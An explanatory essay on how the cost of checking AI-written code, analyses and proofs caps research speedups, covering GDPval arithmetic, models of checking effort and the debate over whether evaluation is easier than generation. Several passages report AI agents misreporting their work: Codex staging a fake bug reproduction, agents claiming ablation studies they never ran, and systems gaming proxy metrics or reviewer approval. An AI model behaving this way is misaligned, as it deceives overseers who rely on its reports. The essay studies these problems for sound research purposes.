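# How the cost of checking limits research speedups from AI-written code, analyses and proofs

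## What it takes to check AI-written research, and why it might limit progress

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write the code for an experiment, analyse the resulting data and draft a mathematical proof, often in minutes or hours when a researcher would need days. Many now work as agents, which carry out a task in many steps, running code and using tools. An agent's output may be wrong, so someone has to check it before anyone can rely on it. Checking, or verification, means finding out whether a piece of work is correct and answers the question asked. Generation means producing the work, whether a person or an AI system does it.

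Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, points out that writing a plausible paper used to take expertise, labour and time, which acted as a rough filter on unreliable work. AI systems have made plausible papers easy to produce, but checking them has not become easier to a comparable degree. Cory-Wright, in *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery*, similarly argues that machines can propose scientific hypotheses faster than laboratories, clinical trials and peer reviewers can test them. If they are right, faster generation will speed up research only as far as checking can keep up.

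### Two forms of the argument

The weak form of the argument is that checking time caps the speedup. The speedup is the time a task takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI, including the time spent specifying the task, waiting, checking and making repairs. If a task takes ten hours without AI and checking the AI's work takes two, the speedup cannot exceed five, however fast the AI is. Computer engineers know this principle as Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a process that nobody has sped up limit the speed of the whole. *When AI builds itself*, from Claude's developer Anthropic, applies the law to the company's own work. As Claude wrote more of the company's code, human review of that code became a new bottleneck.

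The weak form of the claim is close to arithmetic and hard to reject. But it leaves open how high the cap on the speedup is, and a fiftyfold cap would not be a concern.

In its strong form, the claim is that AI help speeds up research only where checking the output takes much less effort than producing it by hand. *Making ChatGPT Useful*, an essay on everyday programming, gives an early version of this idea, recommending tasks whose solutions are "hard to find, easy to verify, and easy to fix". Its example is finding the name of a software library for a certain kind of testing. A programmer who doesn't know the library would have to search for it, but can confirm a suggested name at a glance. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) extends the idea to the whole economy. Its model compares the cost to automate a task, which falls as computing power and accumulated knowledge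 grow, with the cost to verify the result, which doesn't fall as fast because it depends on human time and experience. In the model, when a task is cheap to automate, AI systems produce real value if verification is affordable, and work that only looks valuable if it is too expensive.

For AI to save researchers time, checking its work must take *much* less time than doing the task themselves, because they also have to write the request, wait for the output and repair it, and because some attempts fail. One Useful Thing's *Management as AI superpower* compares the time a person would need for the task with the time it takes to request, wait for and evaluate an AI system's output, taking into account the chance that any one attempt is good enough. Researchers have to evaluate failed attempts too, so if most attempts fail, getting one usable result takes several evaluations, and a modest time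 saving soon disappears.

The strong form can be disputed on two points, the first of which is the standard of checking. Verification cost is the time, money and expertise needed to check a piece of work to the standard its use requires, and some uses require very little checking. Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026), in *Managing Verification Debt*, accept that a speculative idea may stay unchecked during exploration, as long as everyone can see it is provisional. A researcher who wants ten rough ideas for a meeting may gain a lot from an AI system while checking almost nothing.

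The other point is who does the checking. Catalini and colleagues assume that it falls to people in the end, and they warn that an AI checker may share the blind spots of the AI system whose work it checks. Anthropic, for its part, already has an automated Claude reviewer read every proposed change to its code. If such reviewers prove reliable, verification cost falls, the cap rises and the strong form rules out fewer tasks. (Whether checking is in general easier than producing is a separate dispute.)

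### One assisted task, from request to use

Suppose a researcher suspects that a language model gives more false answers to long questions. She asks an agent to write the experiment, run it and report the result.

She begins by specifying the task, which means deciding which questions to use, what counts as long, what counts as a false answer and what to hold fixed between the two groups of questions. This takes her own time and knowledge of the subject. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) divides the human effort in AI-assisted work into specifying, checking, correcting, and breaking the task into pieces that an agent can handle. In Liang's model, the effort of specifying grows with the number of decisions the agent cannot guess, so unfamiliar work needs more instructions than routine work. Anthropic advises scientists who hand long computing jobs to Claude to spend most of their time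 on the instructions.

Generation comes next, which means paying for computing and waiting for results. In research on data systems, trying out different workloads and settings can stretch a single round of an agent's work to hours and a whole project to weeks, according to *From Token Bills to Benchmark Weeks* (2026). *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (2026) describes an AI-assisted search for a counterexample concerning a well-known learning algorithm, in which the waits were long enough to make it worth pursuing several directions in parallel. Doing so makes good use of idle time but also leaves the researcher with more output to check.

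Then the agent reports that long questions do produce more false answers, and she has to decide whether to believe it. Ma lists the steps in checking scientific claims: identifying the central ones, finding the evidence for each, recovering the assumptions (including unwritten ones), testing whether the evidence supports the claims, judging whether the method suits the question and keeping track of the limitations. In our example, she might read the code, go through a sample of the answers by hand and check whether the long questions were also harder. All this takes expert time, and every later reader who wants to be sure has to spend it again.

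The length of an AI's output is a poor guide to how long it takes to check. Celik and Al-Hashimi observe that a brief answer can contain an assumption that takes days to investigate, while a long summary of familiar material may be easy to assess. The time also depends on who is checking, since an expert may settle in minutes a claim that would take a novice days.

Suppose she finds that the scoring script counts a refusal to answer as a false answer. The agent can probably correct the script in a minute, but the whole repair takes longer because she has to describe the fault, wait for a new run and recheck everything that depended on the old scores. The correction may also have introduced a new fault.

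Finally she uses the result, in a paper or as the basis of her next experiment. Any mistake she missed can now harm whoever relies on the result. Celik and Al-Hashimi call the outstanding checks "verification debt", which begins to build up once somebody carries an unexamined contribution into a later claim or decision. Each step that depends on the contribution makes an error in it more damaging and its basis harder to reconstruct. These later effects are easy to leave out when measuring a speedup. A researcher who checks little will record a short assisted time and a large speedup, but the checking she skipped will take up time later, possibly someone else's.

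### Why code, data analyses and proofs differ

The cost of the checking step depends heavily on what the agent has produced.

Code has the advantage that anyone can run it. If it crashes, something is wrong, and programmers can also write tests, which are small programs that check whether the code behaves as intended. Liang notes that automatic tests could, for some tasks, stop the human effort of checking from growing with the size of the output. But *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a guide to the use of AI across the stages of research, warns that generated code may run successfully while implementing the wrong algorithm. Such errors are especially hard to notice in research code. A user will notice when a button on a web page does nothing, but a wrong number from an experiment looks much like a right one because nobody knew the result beforehand.

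The checker also can't always trust the agent's demonstrations. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, the programmer Luu describes a video in which Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, appeared to reproduce a software bug. Luu tried to reproduce the bug by hand and found that the agent had built an artificial browser environment to stage it.

A data analysis usually has no known correct answer to check against. The analyst has to decide which records to exclude, which variables to adjust for and which statistical model to fit, and competent people can decide differently. A checker can confirm that the code carries out the stated choices without knowing whether those choices were good. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) observe in their survey of AI systems that do research, *Autonomous Research Agents*, that agents that turn data into written analyses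 mostly grade their own work. This saves human time but provides no independent check.

A reader can in principle check a proof line by line, because each step either follows from what came before or does not. This is slow, skilled work, and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) says that AI systems can now generate papers much faster than mathematicians can referee them. Software called a proof assistant, such as Lean, can check each step mechanically if the proof is written in the software's own language. Ding and colleagues class proof assistants as sound verifiers, meaning they do not accept invalid proofs.

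A person then only has to check that the formal statement, which is the theorem as written in the proof assistant's language, matches the claim the mathematician had in mind. Keles argues in a blog post on the limits of verifiability that a perfect prover does not supply good theorems, and that even a good theorem in plain language can change its meaning when translated into formal language.

Many projects combine code, analyses or proofs, and checking them includes checking that the parts match. *Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I* (2026), which is about agents that design algorithms and write proofs about them, mentions the risk of subtle mismatches between a proof and the program that is supposed to implement it. If the two don't match, the proof's guarantee doesn't apply to the program, even if the proof is sound and the program runs.

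### Errors that nobody notices, and scores that stand in for something else

Four terms are needed to describe how checking fails.

A *silent bug* is an error that produces a believable but wrong result without stopping the code. For example, a script that accidentally puts some of a model's training questions into its test set will overstate the model's accuracy without warning.

An *escaped error* is an error still present when someone hands over or uses the work. If the researchers publish that inflated accuracy, the overlap between training and test questions becomes an escaped error. A silent bug that a colleague catches before then is not one. An escaped error can also be a false statement in a report. The talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* describes agents that claim to have done an ablation study (an experiment that removes part of a model to see what changes) when their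 code shows they didn't. A reader who never opens the code will miss this.

*Ground truth* is an independent correct answer that output can be compared with. For instance, when researchers train a model to pursue a hidden goal, they can compare an agent's guess about the goal with the one they planted. Ground truth makes checking easier, which is a reason to build such artificial cases. But success on a planted goal may not carry over to goals that a model has picked up by accident.

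A *proxy metric* is a measurable score that stands in for what the researcher wants to know. For example, a model's score on an honesty test stands in for whether it will deceive people once it is in use. Alignment research tries to make AI systems act as their developers intend. It has to rely on proxy metrics, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) explain in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, because nobody can safely test a powerful and possibly misaligned system by putting it where it could do serious harm. An agent can raise a proxy metric, and a machine can confirm the rise, even if the property of interest does not change.

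### Is it correct, does it answer the question, and does anyone understand it?

People who say that they have "checked" an AI system's output may mean quite different things by it.

They may mean that the output is correct on its own terms: the code does what its description says, the arithmetic is right, and the proof has no gap. Tests and proof assistants help most with checking this.

They may mean that the output answers the question asked. A script with no bugs can still measure accuracy on the wrong set of questions. To notice this, the checker has to know what the researcher wanted, which may not all be in the written request. Verification, as defined above, covers both correctness and fit to the question, so a machine that establishes only correctness completes only part of it.

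Or they may mean that somebody understands the output well enough to explain why it holds and to build on it. Writing about its own software, Anthropic gives two separate criteria for good code, that it works and that another engineer can understand and extend it. Understanding is not part of verification as defined here, though the two affect each other. A person who understands an analysis can check it with less effort and will find the next error sooner. Celik and Al-Hashimi warn that growing familiarity with a line of AI-generated reasoning can make people feel they understand it when they don't.

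The three jobs are easiest to tell apart in mathematics. Celik and Al-Hashimi use the example of OpenAI's claimed result on the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid motion. Formal verification can establish that a proof is valid for the statement given to the proof assistant. People still have to judge whether that statement matches the intended problem, and then work out what the result adds to mathematics. These jobs need different people and different amounts of time, so a single figure for "the cost of checking" can mislead unless it is clear which jobs it covers.

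### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence bear on the two forms of the argument. Formal models yield exact consequences, but only of the assumptions built into them. Timing studies measure the speedup directly, though only for particular tasks and the tools available at the time, and they may stop measuring before anyone relies on the work. Audits of finished work find errors that escaped checking but don't show how much effort it would have taken to prevent them. Having many AI runs analyse the same data shows how much their answers vary, although agreement among them would not prove them right. Experiments on reviewers measure how many known errors people catch. Cases from mathematics and alignment research describe the checking in much more detail, but people tend to write up the striking ones.

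## How checking time caps the speedup

Quantifying the weak form of the argument requires knowing how long a task takes by hand, how long the AI's version takes to check, and how often that version is good enough. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) estimated all three for professional work, using OpenAI's benchmark of the same name, which has tasks from 44 occupations. The products include legal briefs, engineering blueprints and nursing care plans (OpenAI, *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks*, 2025). Experts in each occupation compared unlabelled versions by AI systems and a professional. Little of this work is research, but the same arithmetic applies to any task that someone gives to an AI system and then checks.

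### One draft and one review

Suppose a professional asks a model for a draft and reviews it. If the draft is good enough she uses it, and if not she does the whole task by hand. She always spends the model's working time, M, and the review time, R. With probability w she accepts the draft and is finished. With probability 1 − w she still has the task to do, which takes H. Her expected time is therefore

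M + R + (1 − w)H

and the speedup is H divided by this sum. Since she would have spent H anyway, the AI saves her time only if the sum is smaller than H, which simplifies to

M + R < wH.

The left side is the time she risks on the attempt. The right side is the time she can expect to save, which is the time the manual work would take multiplied by the chance that she avoids it.

In GDPval's set of 220 tasks with published materials, professionals took an average of 404 minutes to do a task (H), and reviewing the model's output took an average of 109 (R). GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model in 2025, worked about 90 times faster than the professionals, so its time per task (M) was about 4.5 minutes. The experts preferred its version 39% of the time, and Patwardhan and colleagues use this win rate as w. A professional who tries GPT-5 first, and does the task herself if the output falls short, can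 therefore expect to spend 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, a speedup of 1.12. Running the model and reviewing its output takes 113.5 minutes and saves an expected 158, for a net gain of about 44 minutes on a task of nearly seven hours.

The paper gives the same calculation for three other OpenAI models. The last three columns show speedups, and a value below 1 means the AI slowed the work.

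| Model | Win rate | Model time alone | One try, then by hand | Repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

GPT-4o was the fastest of the four but the only one that slowed the professional down. Only one draft in eight was good enough, so she spent 110 minutes to save an average of 50.

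In the last column she keeps asking for new drafts until one is acceptable. This takes 1/w drafts on average, so her expected time is (M + R)/w. With GPT-5 she needs about 2.6 drafts and 291 minutes. With GPT-4o she needs eight drafts and nearly fifteen hours, almost all of it spent reviewing. Each new attempt takes as long as the first and has the same expected time savings, so trying again saves more time on average if the first try was worth making and loses more if it wasn't.

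If the model were perfect (w = 1), she would never have to redo anything, but she would still spend 113.5 minutes per task, a speedup of 3.6. Making the model instantaneous as well would raise the speedup only to 3.7. For a tenfold speedup, she would have to finish each task in 40 minutes. At GPT-5's win rate, with repeated tries, M + R would have to fall to about 16 minutes, a seventh of its original value. With a single try at that win rate, a tenfold speedup is impossible even if review takes no time, because she would still do 61% of the tasks by hand, which limits the speedup to 1.6.

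These win rates are out of date. Mint's *ChatGPT GPT-5.5 vs Claude Opus 4.7 vs Gemini 3.1 Pro* gives a GDPval score of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, a model from April 2026. The score may count ties as well as wins. If we use it as w anyway and leave the two times as they were, the speedup is 2.3 with one try and 3.0 with repeated tries. That is a real improvement on 1.12 and 1.39, and it also uses up most of the room below the cap. A better model can't raise the cap itself, which contains no w. Only quicker review can. (Artificial Analysis (2026) has scores for still newer models on its own version of the benchmark, but in Elo points, a relative rating that doesn't supply a value for w.)

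GDPval's prompts also contain everything the model needs. In GDPx, a test from the research firm SemiAnalysis, models have to find the relevant facts themselves, in one task among about 2,000 files. The best model scores 12%, according to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*. Some fields in the test use graded scores instead of pass or fail, as Menow's *Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT* notes, so the score isn't quite an acceptance rate. If it were, an attempt would save time on average only when waiting and review together took less than 12% of the manual time.

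### How long it is worth checking

So far we have assumed that review takes a fixed 109 minutes and always ends in the right verdict. In practice, people decide how long to check, and they miss things. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models this decision. It is a preprint by one independent researcher, who prepared it with substantial help from Claude. It includes a re-analysis of a trial with programmers and a small experiment on AI reviewers, but its model of checking is theoretical, and nobody has yet tested it on people.

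Lijo treats checking as a search. A draft contains an error with probability q. In his worked example, a person takes 5 minutes on average to find an error if there is one, and 10 minutes to fix it. An error she misses takes up 600 minutes of her time or someone else's later. The chance that she has not yet found an existing error falls exponentially as she looks, halving about every three and a half minutes, so the early minutes of checking are the most useful.

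A missed error would lose her 600 minutes and a caught one takes 10 to repair, so catching an error saves 590 minutes. If q is the chance that the draft contains an error, her chance of catching one in the first minute of checking is roughly q/5. That minute therefore saves about 118q minutes on average, which is more than the minute it takes only if q is above 1/118, or 0.85%. Below this threshold she should use the draft unchecked. In general, the threshold is the average time to find an error divided by the time saved by catching one.

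If the model's error rate, q, is above the threshold, she should keep checking until the probability that the draft contains an undetected error falls to 0.85%. After that, another minute of checking saves less than a minute on average. Reaching this point takes 5 × ln(q/0.85%) minutes, where ln is the natural logarithm. That is 12.3 minutes for a model that errs in 10% of drafts and less than a minute for one that errs in 1%. Because checking time grows with the logarithm of the error rate, a tenfold fall in the error rate saves 11.5 minutes wherever it starts, provided it ends above the threshold.

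The finished work contains errors at the same rate, 0.85%, whether the model errs in 10% of drafts or in 1%, because the person with the better model stops checking sooner. Better models therefore save time but don't reduce errors in the finished work until they are good enough for her to skip checking altogether, and establishing that takes hundreds of audits that find no errors. Making output easier to check does reduce errors. If she could find errors in half the time, the threshold would fall to 0.42% and half as many would escape.

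She loses time when she trusts the model too much. Suppose 10% of its drafts contain an error but she believes only 1% do. She checks each draft for less than a minute instead of twelve and, with fewer repairs to make, finishes about 12 minutes earlier. But 8.5% of her drafts now go out with an error, ten times as many as before, and the extra errors lose her an average of 46 minutes per draft, for a net loss of about 34 minutes. Overestimating the error rate tenfold wastes only 7 minutes.

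The logarithmic law and the constant escape rate depend on the exponential search and on a person who decides in advance how long to look. Lijo tried two other detection curves, and under both the logarithmic law failed and the escape rate drifted. The result about over-trust, that someone who expects fewer errors never checks for longer and never lets fewer through, holds for any detection curve. All the results assume that a draft has at most one error that matters and that repairs introduce no new ones. They also assume that the checker counts all the time lost to an escaped error, which is doubtful in research, where later readers often lose that time. If she counts only 60 of the 600 minutes, her threshold rises to 10%, and she may reasonably, from her own point of view, check nothing.

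*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where errors have serious consequences, disputes another assumption, that an error takes as long to find in a good model's drafts as in a bad one's. Human inspectors miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so very accurate output may take longer to check. If so, Lijo's formula overestimates the time saved by the most accurate models. The exponential curve also overestimates how many hard errors are found, since it implies that a checker who spends enough time will find every error. Someone who doesn't know why a statistical test is unsuitable won't find that error by spending longer on the code.

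### Whether to delegate at all

In Lijo's model, the worker has already accepted a draft from the AI. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who first chooses whether to delegate the task, and then how hard to check the result. Her best choice is always one of three: do it by hand, delegate and check, or delegate without checking. She switches between these abruptly, so a slight change in the AI's quality or in her own skill at checking can take her from doing everything herself to delegating everything. The switches are abrupt because the paper assumes that each additional bit of delegation is worth the same as the last. They become gradual if each additional bit is worth less than the last.

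A better AI system can lead to worse work. In the paper's illustration, a worker succeeds 75% of the time by hand, the AI succeeds 65% of the time, and success is worth 14 units to her. Suppose she is so bad at checking that it isn't worth her effort, and that doing the task herself takes effort she values at 1.5 units. Delegating lowers her expected benefit from success by 14 × 0.10 = 1.4 units, which is less than the effort it saves, so she delegates. If the AI succeeded only 60% of the time, she would lose 2.1 units by delegating, so she would do the work herself. Improving the AI from 60% to 65% therefore lowers her success rate from 75% to 65%. She has judged the AI correctly and is better off, but her employer is worse off because it values success more and her effort less than she does.

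Huang and colleagues also fit the model to one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-rays. With the AI's help, the clinician took about a third less time per case but got every diagnosis right in only 39.5% of cases, down from 44.7% without it. In the fitted model, checking took up 91% of the assisted time and caught only 9% of the AI's errors. Results from one clinician can't be generalized, and the researchers present the exercise as a way to estimate the model's inputs from data. But it does show that someone can spend most of their time checking and still catch few errors, which GDPval's formula cannot represent.

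Catalini and colleagues ask which tasks are worth verifying. In their model, the cost of verifying is an expert's wage multiplied by the time it takes to find out whether the output is good, divided by her experience. That time is milliseconds for a program that won't compile, but can be years for an investment in a new company. Experience shortens the check but may not make it cheaper. If an expert with twice the experience charges three times the wage, her check costs 50% more.

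A task is too costly to verify when this cost exceeds the verification budget, the most that anyone is willing to pay to have the output checked. Checking the same analysis could be worth a week of an expert's time in a drug trial but not even an hour in a blog post. Tasks that are cheap to automate but too costly to verify fall into what the paper calls the "Runaway Risk Zone", where people have a reason to use AI output unchecked. As the volume of output grows, checkers have to settle for samples and automated tests.

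Counting the whole wait as checking time is debatable. The stated reason is that somebody remains responsible for the outcome until it is known, but this fits an investor better than a researcher, who can do other things while a replication runs. A researcher also rarely has to wait the full time, because she can often design a quicker test.

### From one task to a whole project

A research project includes much that the AI doesn't speed up at all. If a fraction p of the work becomes s times faster, Amdahl's law gives the speedup of the whole as

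1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

*Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) works through an example from chip design. If writing the design takes 20% of the total time and becomes twenty times faster, the whole process becomes only 1.235 times faster. If writing took no time at all, the process would be 1.25 times faster.

Suppose a researcher would need 400 hours to run a study by hand. An AI can do three of the stages twenty times faster than she can, but she has to check its output.

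| Stage | By hand | With AI, unchecked | With AI, checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question and designing the experiment | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Writing the code | 120 | 6 | 40 |
| Running the experiment | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Analysing the results | 80 | 4 | 40 |
| Drafting the paper | 40 | 2 | 20 |
| Discussion and revision | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Total hours | 400 | 172 | 260 |

Checking reduces the project's speedup from 2.3 times to 1.5. She and the AI now spend 100 hours on the three assisted stages, 88 of them on checking and repair. An infinitely fast AI would remove the other 12 hours and raise the speedup to 1.6. Halving the time spent on checking and repair would save 44 hours and raise it to 1.9. In a project like this one, a tool that makes code easier to check would save more time than any further increase in the speed of writing it.

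The figures in the table also depend on her finding the errors in time. If a silent bug turns up only during revision, and she has to spend 100 hours rerunning the experiment and rechecking the analysis, the speedup falls to 1.1. Hand-written code has silent bugs too, so the comparison should count only the additional ones that come from using AI.

A project's calendar time can differ from the sum of its hours. *Between Spark and Silicon* points out that people can overlap generating and checking, which shortens the calendar time even if the total work stays the same. For example, our researcher could check the analysis code while the experiment runs. But producing a draft sooner gains nothing if it would have sat waiting for a busy reviewer anyway.

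### Four objections

GDPval's formula counts the time spent checking the AI's work but not the time spent checking the professional's. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the professional's work might also be unacceptable. If work done by hand needs the same 109 minutes of review, the unaided time rises to 513 minutes, GPT-5's speedup with one try from 1.12 to 1.20, and the cap from 3.6 to 4.5. GPT-4o still makes the work slower. Counting this review therefore changes the numbers modestly. The change is smaller when the professional checks her own work as she goes, because her 404 minutes already include some of the checking and she knows which parts she was unsure of.

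The objection about redoing failed drafts is more damaging. People who find a few faults in a draft usually fix them rather than start again. Lijo lets the time spent on a failed draft range from nothing to a full redo, which puts GPT-5's speedup with one try between 1.12 and 3.56. If repairs take a quarter of the time needed to do the task manually, the speedup is 2.3. The win rate is also a harsh standard for acceptance, since a draft can lose to an expert's version and still be usable. When other experts rated GPT-5's losing drafts, only about 29% of their ratings classed the work as bad or catastrophic. If the professional rejected only that share of the losing drafts and redid them in full, the speedup would be about 2.2.

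Quick repairs also weaken the strong form of the argument. When each failure meant starting again, GPT-5's help stopped saving time once M and R together passed 158 minutes, or 39% of the manual time. If repairs take a quarter of the manual time, the limit rises to 342 minutes, or 85%. Checking can then take most of the manual time and the AI still saves a little. A small gain therefore doesn't seem to require checking to be much faster than producing, as long as most of the draft is worth keeping. A large gain still does, because faster repairs don't raise the cap. Repairs can also be slow, since a wrong assumption at the start of an analysis may leave nothing worth keeping.

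Lijo's threshold handles low-stakes exploration well, where work hardly needs checking. If an escaped error wastes 30 minutes instead of 600, the threshold rises from 0.85% to 25%, so even output from a model that is wrong 20% of the time isn't worth checking. Only the time spent on the request and on waiting then limits the speedup. But the threshold falls again once a researcher builds an experiment on one of the ideas, and a check she was right to skip earlier may then be well worth doing.

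Finally, AI makes possible work that nobody would have done by hand. Liang mentions a counterpart to Amdahl's law, Gustafson's law, under which people use extra processors to do more work in the same time rather than the same work in less time. For example, a researcher might use AI to run a robustness analysis that she would otherwise have skipped because it would have taken her 40 hours. She hasn't saved 40 hours, since she was never going to spend them. But reporting a speedup near 1 would be just as misleading if she learned something she needed to know from the analysis. It makes sense to compare the value of the result with the hours she spends specifying and checking it, but formulas for time saved don't include that value.

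Doing more work doesn't remove the limit if she means to check all of it. With 20 hours a week and GDPval's averages, she could produce three pieces of work by hand or review eleven from a perfect and instantaneous AI, so the same ratio of 3.7 also caps the volume of her work. If she takes on more than she can review, the excess may pile up. *Queue & AI* (2026) describes how review queues lengthen and how errors that a hurried reviewer misses come back later as rework, which takes up the same hours. Alternatively, the errors may accumulate. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the example of an agency that receives three times as many applications and halves its error rate per application, but still approves 50% more harmful ones than before.

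## Is checking research easier than producing it?

The calculations so far took the review time, R, as given. Some alignment researchers plan to have AI systems do alignment research that people then check, so the field has long debated whether R is usually much smaller than H, the time the work takes by hand. The debate starts from an idea in theoretical computer science.

### The argument from NP

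Complexity theory sorts problems by how quickly the time needed to solve them grows as the input gets longer. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, which grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. The class NP contains those where every "yes" has a short piece of evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. For example, the number 83 is evidence that 8,051 has a factor between 2 and 90, and one division confirms it (8,051 ÷ 83 = 97). Someone who had to find that factor by trying the primes in order would reach it on the 23rd attempt. With numbers hundreds of digits long, checking a factor is still quick, but nobody knows a practical way to find one in the hard cases on an ordinary computer.

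Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, some problems have solutions that can be checked in polynomial time but not found in polynomial time. Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk from his time leading alignment research at OpenAI, treats this as one case of a general principle that evaluation is easier than generation. His other examples include sport, where spectators can see who is winning without being able to play well, and smartphones, which buyers can compare without being able to build one. He notes exceptions, such as breaking a code, which is much harder than encrypting a message.

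The alignment researcher John Wentworth replies in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that the argument from NP is nearly circular, because NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. The conjecture that P ≠ NP therefore compares checking with solving only for those problems, and it does not address how many research tasks have solutions that are easy to check.

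Problems in NP are also guaranteed to have easily checked evidence only when the answer is "yes". A school can show that a timetable without clashes exists by producing one, but showing that none exists may require ruling out every possible timetable. Similarly, one failing input proves that a program contains a bug, but a researcher usually wants to know that the program contains no bugs before she relies on it, and this may require ruling out failure on every possible input.

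### Programs that halt

Wentworth's counterexample to the general principle is about programs that halt, meaning they eventually stop instead of running forever. Writing one is easy, since a single line that prints a word will do. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can check, for every possible program, whether it halts.

Several commenters objected that the comparison is lopsided, because the producer writes one program of her choice while the checker has to handle every possible program. A researcher checks only one output at a time. Trivial programs are also easy to check, since a program with no loops or recursion always halts.

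She can also send back anything too obscure to judge. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, compares Wentworth's example to an order for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Deciding whether a pile of 6.0000001 inches qualifies would take very precise instruments, but the customer can ask for a taller one. Many websites similarly avoid hard checks by accepting comments only in a restricted format that can't contain harmful code. In the previous section's formula, sending back obscure work lowers R, but it also lowers w, the chance that a draft is accepted, because some of the rejected work will have been correct.

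The producer can make checking easier by supplying evidence. Suppose someone multiplies the primes 83 and 97 and claims that the result, 8,051, is the product of exactly two primes. A checker who has only the number must factor it, but one who also has the two primes only has to multiply them and confirm that each is prime. An agent that reports an experimental result can hand over its code, the individual answers it scored and a log of every run. This evidence needs checking too, as Luu found when Codex staged its demonstration of a bug.

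One commenter adds a short proof that, for a question with a definite answer, checking never has to be harder than solving. The checker can ignore the evidence, solve the problem herself and compare answers. R therefore never has to exceed H, but the AI saves no time if the two are equal. She also learns little from comparing answers on a data analysis, because competent analysts can reach different ones.

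These replies show that the halting example fails as an argument about ordinary research outputs. Wentworth answers that the example was never about borderline cases. He argues that checking becomes hard when the checker must handle any work she receives, including work that someone or something has shaped to get past her. Asking for another attempt doesn't help if she can't tell that the first one was bad.

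### The case that evaluation is easier

Christiano bases his own case more on experience than on complexity theory. He notes that people find it easier to review papers than to write them, and that investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort it took to commit. Wentworth answers that reviewing is easier only because reviewers don't have to catch everything. If missing a flaw carried the death penalty, he says, hardly anyone would feel competent to review a paper. Christiano replies that nobody would be competent to write a paper either if errors carried the same penalty.

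Christiano is right that a fair comparison holds checking and producing research to the same standard. But reviewers of human work can be less thorough partly because the author has spent weeks with the data and noticed many problems. When an agent has done the analysis, perhaps no person has worked that closely with the data, and the usual review may let more errors through.

Both Leike and Christiano rely most on a narrower claim, that confirming a flaw is easier than finding one. In Leike's example, one language model writes a lot of code and another looks for bugs. The second model identifies the faulty line and an input that triggers the fault, and a person can then confirm the bug in far less time than she would have needed to find it. Leike imagines repeating this in levels. People first train assistants on tasks they can evaluate alone, then use those assistants to help evaluate harder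 tasks and train better assistants on them, and so on. He concedes that at the higher levels it becomes hard to know when to trust the assistant.

A commenter on Wentworth's post asks how this process would ever end. An assistant points out a problem, the researcher fixes it, and the assistant points out another, but she never has good reason to believe that no problems remain. For many purposes she doesn't need that assurance. In Lijo's model of checking, she stops once the remaining risk is small enough for the stakes. But she still has to estimate that risk, and she can't do that just from a list of the flaws found so far.

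An audience member at Leike's talk raised a more encouraging result from complexity theory, a 1990 result about interactive proofs. It shows that a checker with little computing power can verify answers from a far more powerful prover she doesn't trust by asking it randomly chosen questions. This works for a class of problems that most theorists believe is much larger than NP, including which side can force a win in games like chess. But the method relies on translating the problem into equations about polynomials, and Leike could not think of a counterpart for ordinary arguments.

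Leike's research strategy depends on these claims. His March 2022 blog post *A minimal viable product for alignment* proposes building an AI system that is good enough at alignment research to help develop better alignment techniques, rather than solving the whole problem in advance. People would have to evaluate the system's work. Leike told the 80,000 Hours podcast that evaluation is easier than generation for many tasks, "including alignment research".

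In the 2023 talk he defends this by arguing that if good alignment ideas were as hard to evaluate as to invent, nobody who had one could convince anyone else, and the field would have to wait for each researcher to have the same idea independently. This is a good reason to think that recognising good ideas takes researchers less work than inventing them. But it doesn't show how much less, or how many bad ideas researchers accept along with the good ones.

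### Arguments with hidden flaws

Wentworth's main objection to Leike's plan concerns the second of these gaps. Training an AI system to produce proposals that reviewers approve of rewards it for sound proposals and also for unsound ones that fool reviewers. Reviewers' approval is a proxy for soundness, and it stops being a good guide once people optimise for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law.

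He supports the objection by arguing that, of all the possible ten-page documents that look like good alignment proposals, far fewer must be good than bad. Another of Leike's readers illustrated this with made-up numbers. If 2^200 possible proposals look promising and 2^100 of them are correct, only about one promising proposal in 10^30 is correct. A system that searched only for proposals that win approval would almost never find a correct one.

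Christiano objects that the same count applies to human authors, who do sometimes write good proposals. The argument assumes that the author picks at random from everything persuasive, but people trying to get the right answer don't. Wentworth accepts that people have this advantage, because an author can observe her own reasoning and trust the process that led to the proposal. Whether an AI system shares it depends on how its developers trained it. A system trained to imitate careful researchers is less likely to write persuasive but bad proposals than one rewarded for winning approval.

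Christiano also thinks that fooling a reviewer is easier than doing good work when she has little time, but that doing good work soon becomes easier if she has longer and can hear from well-informed critics. This is plausible and reassuring about safety, but it is less reassuring about the speed of research, because such evaluations take a lot of expert time.

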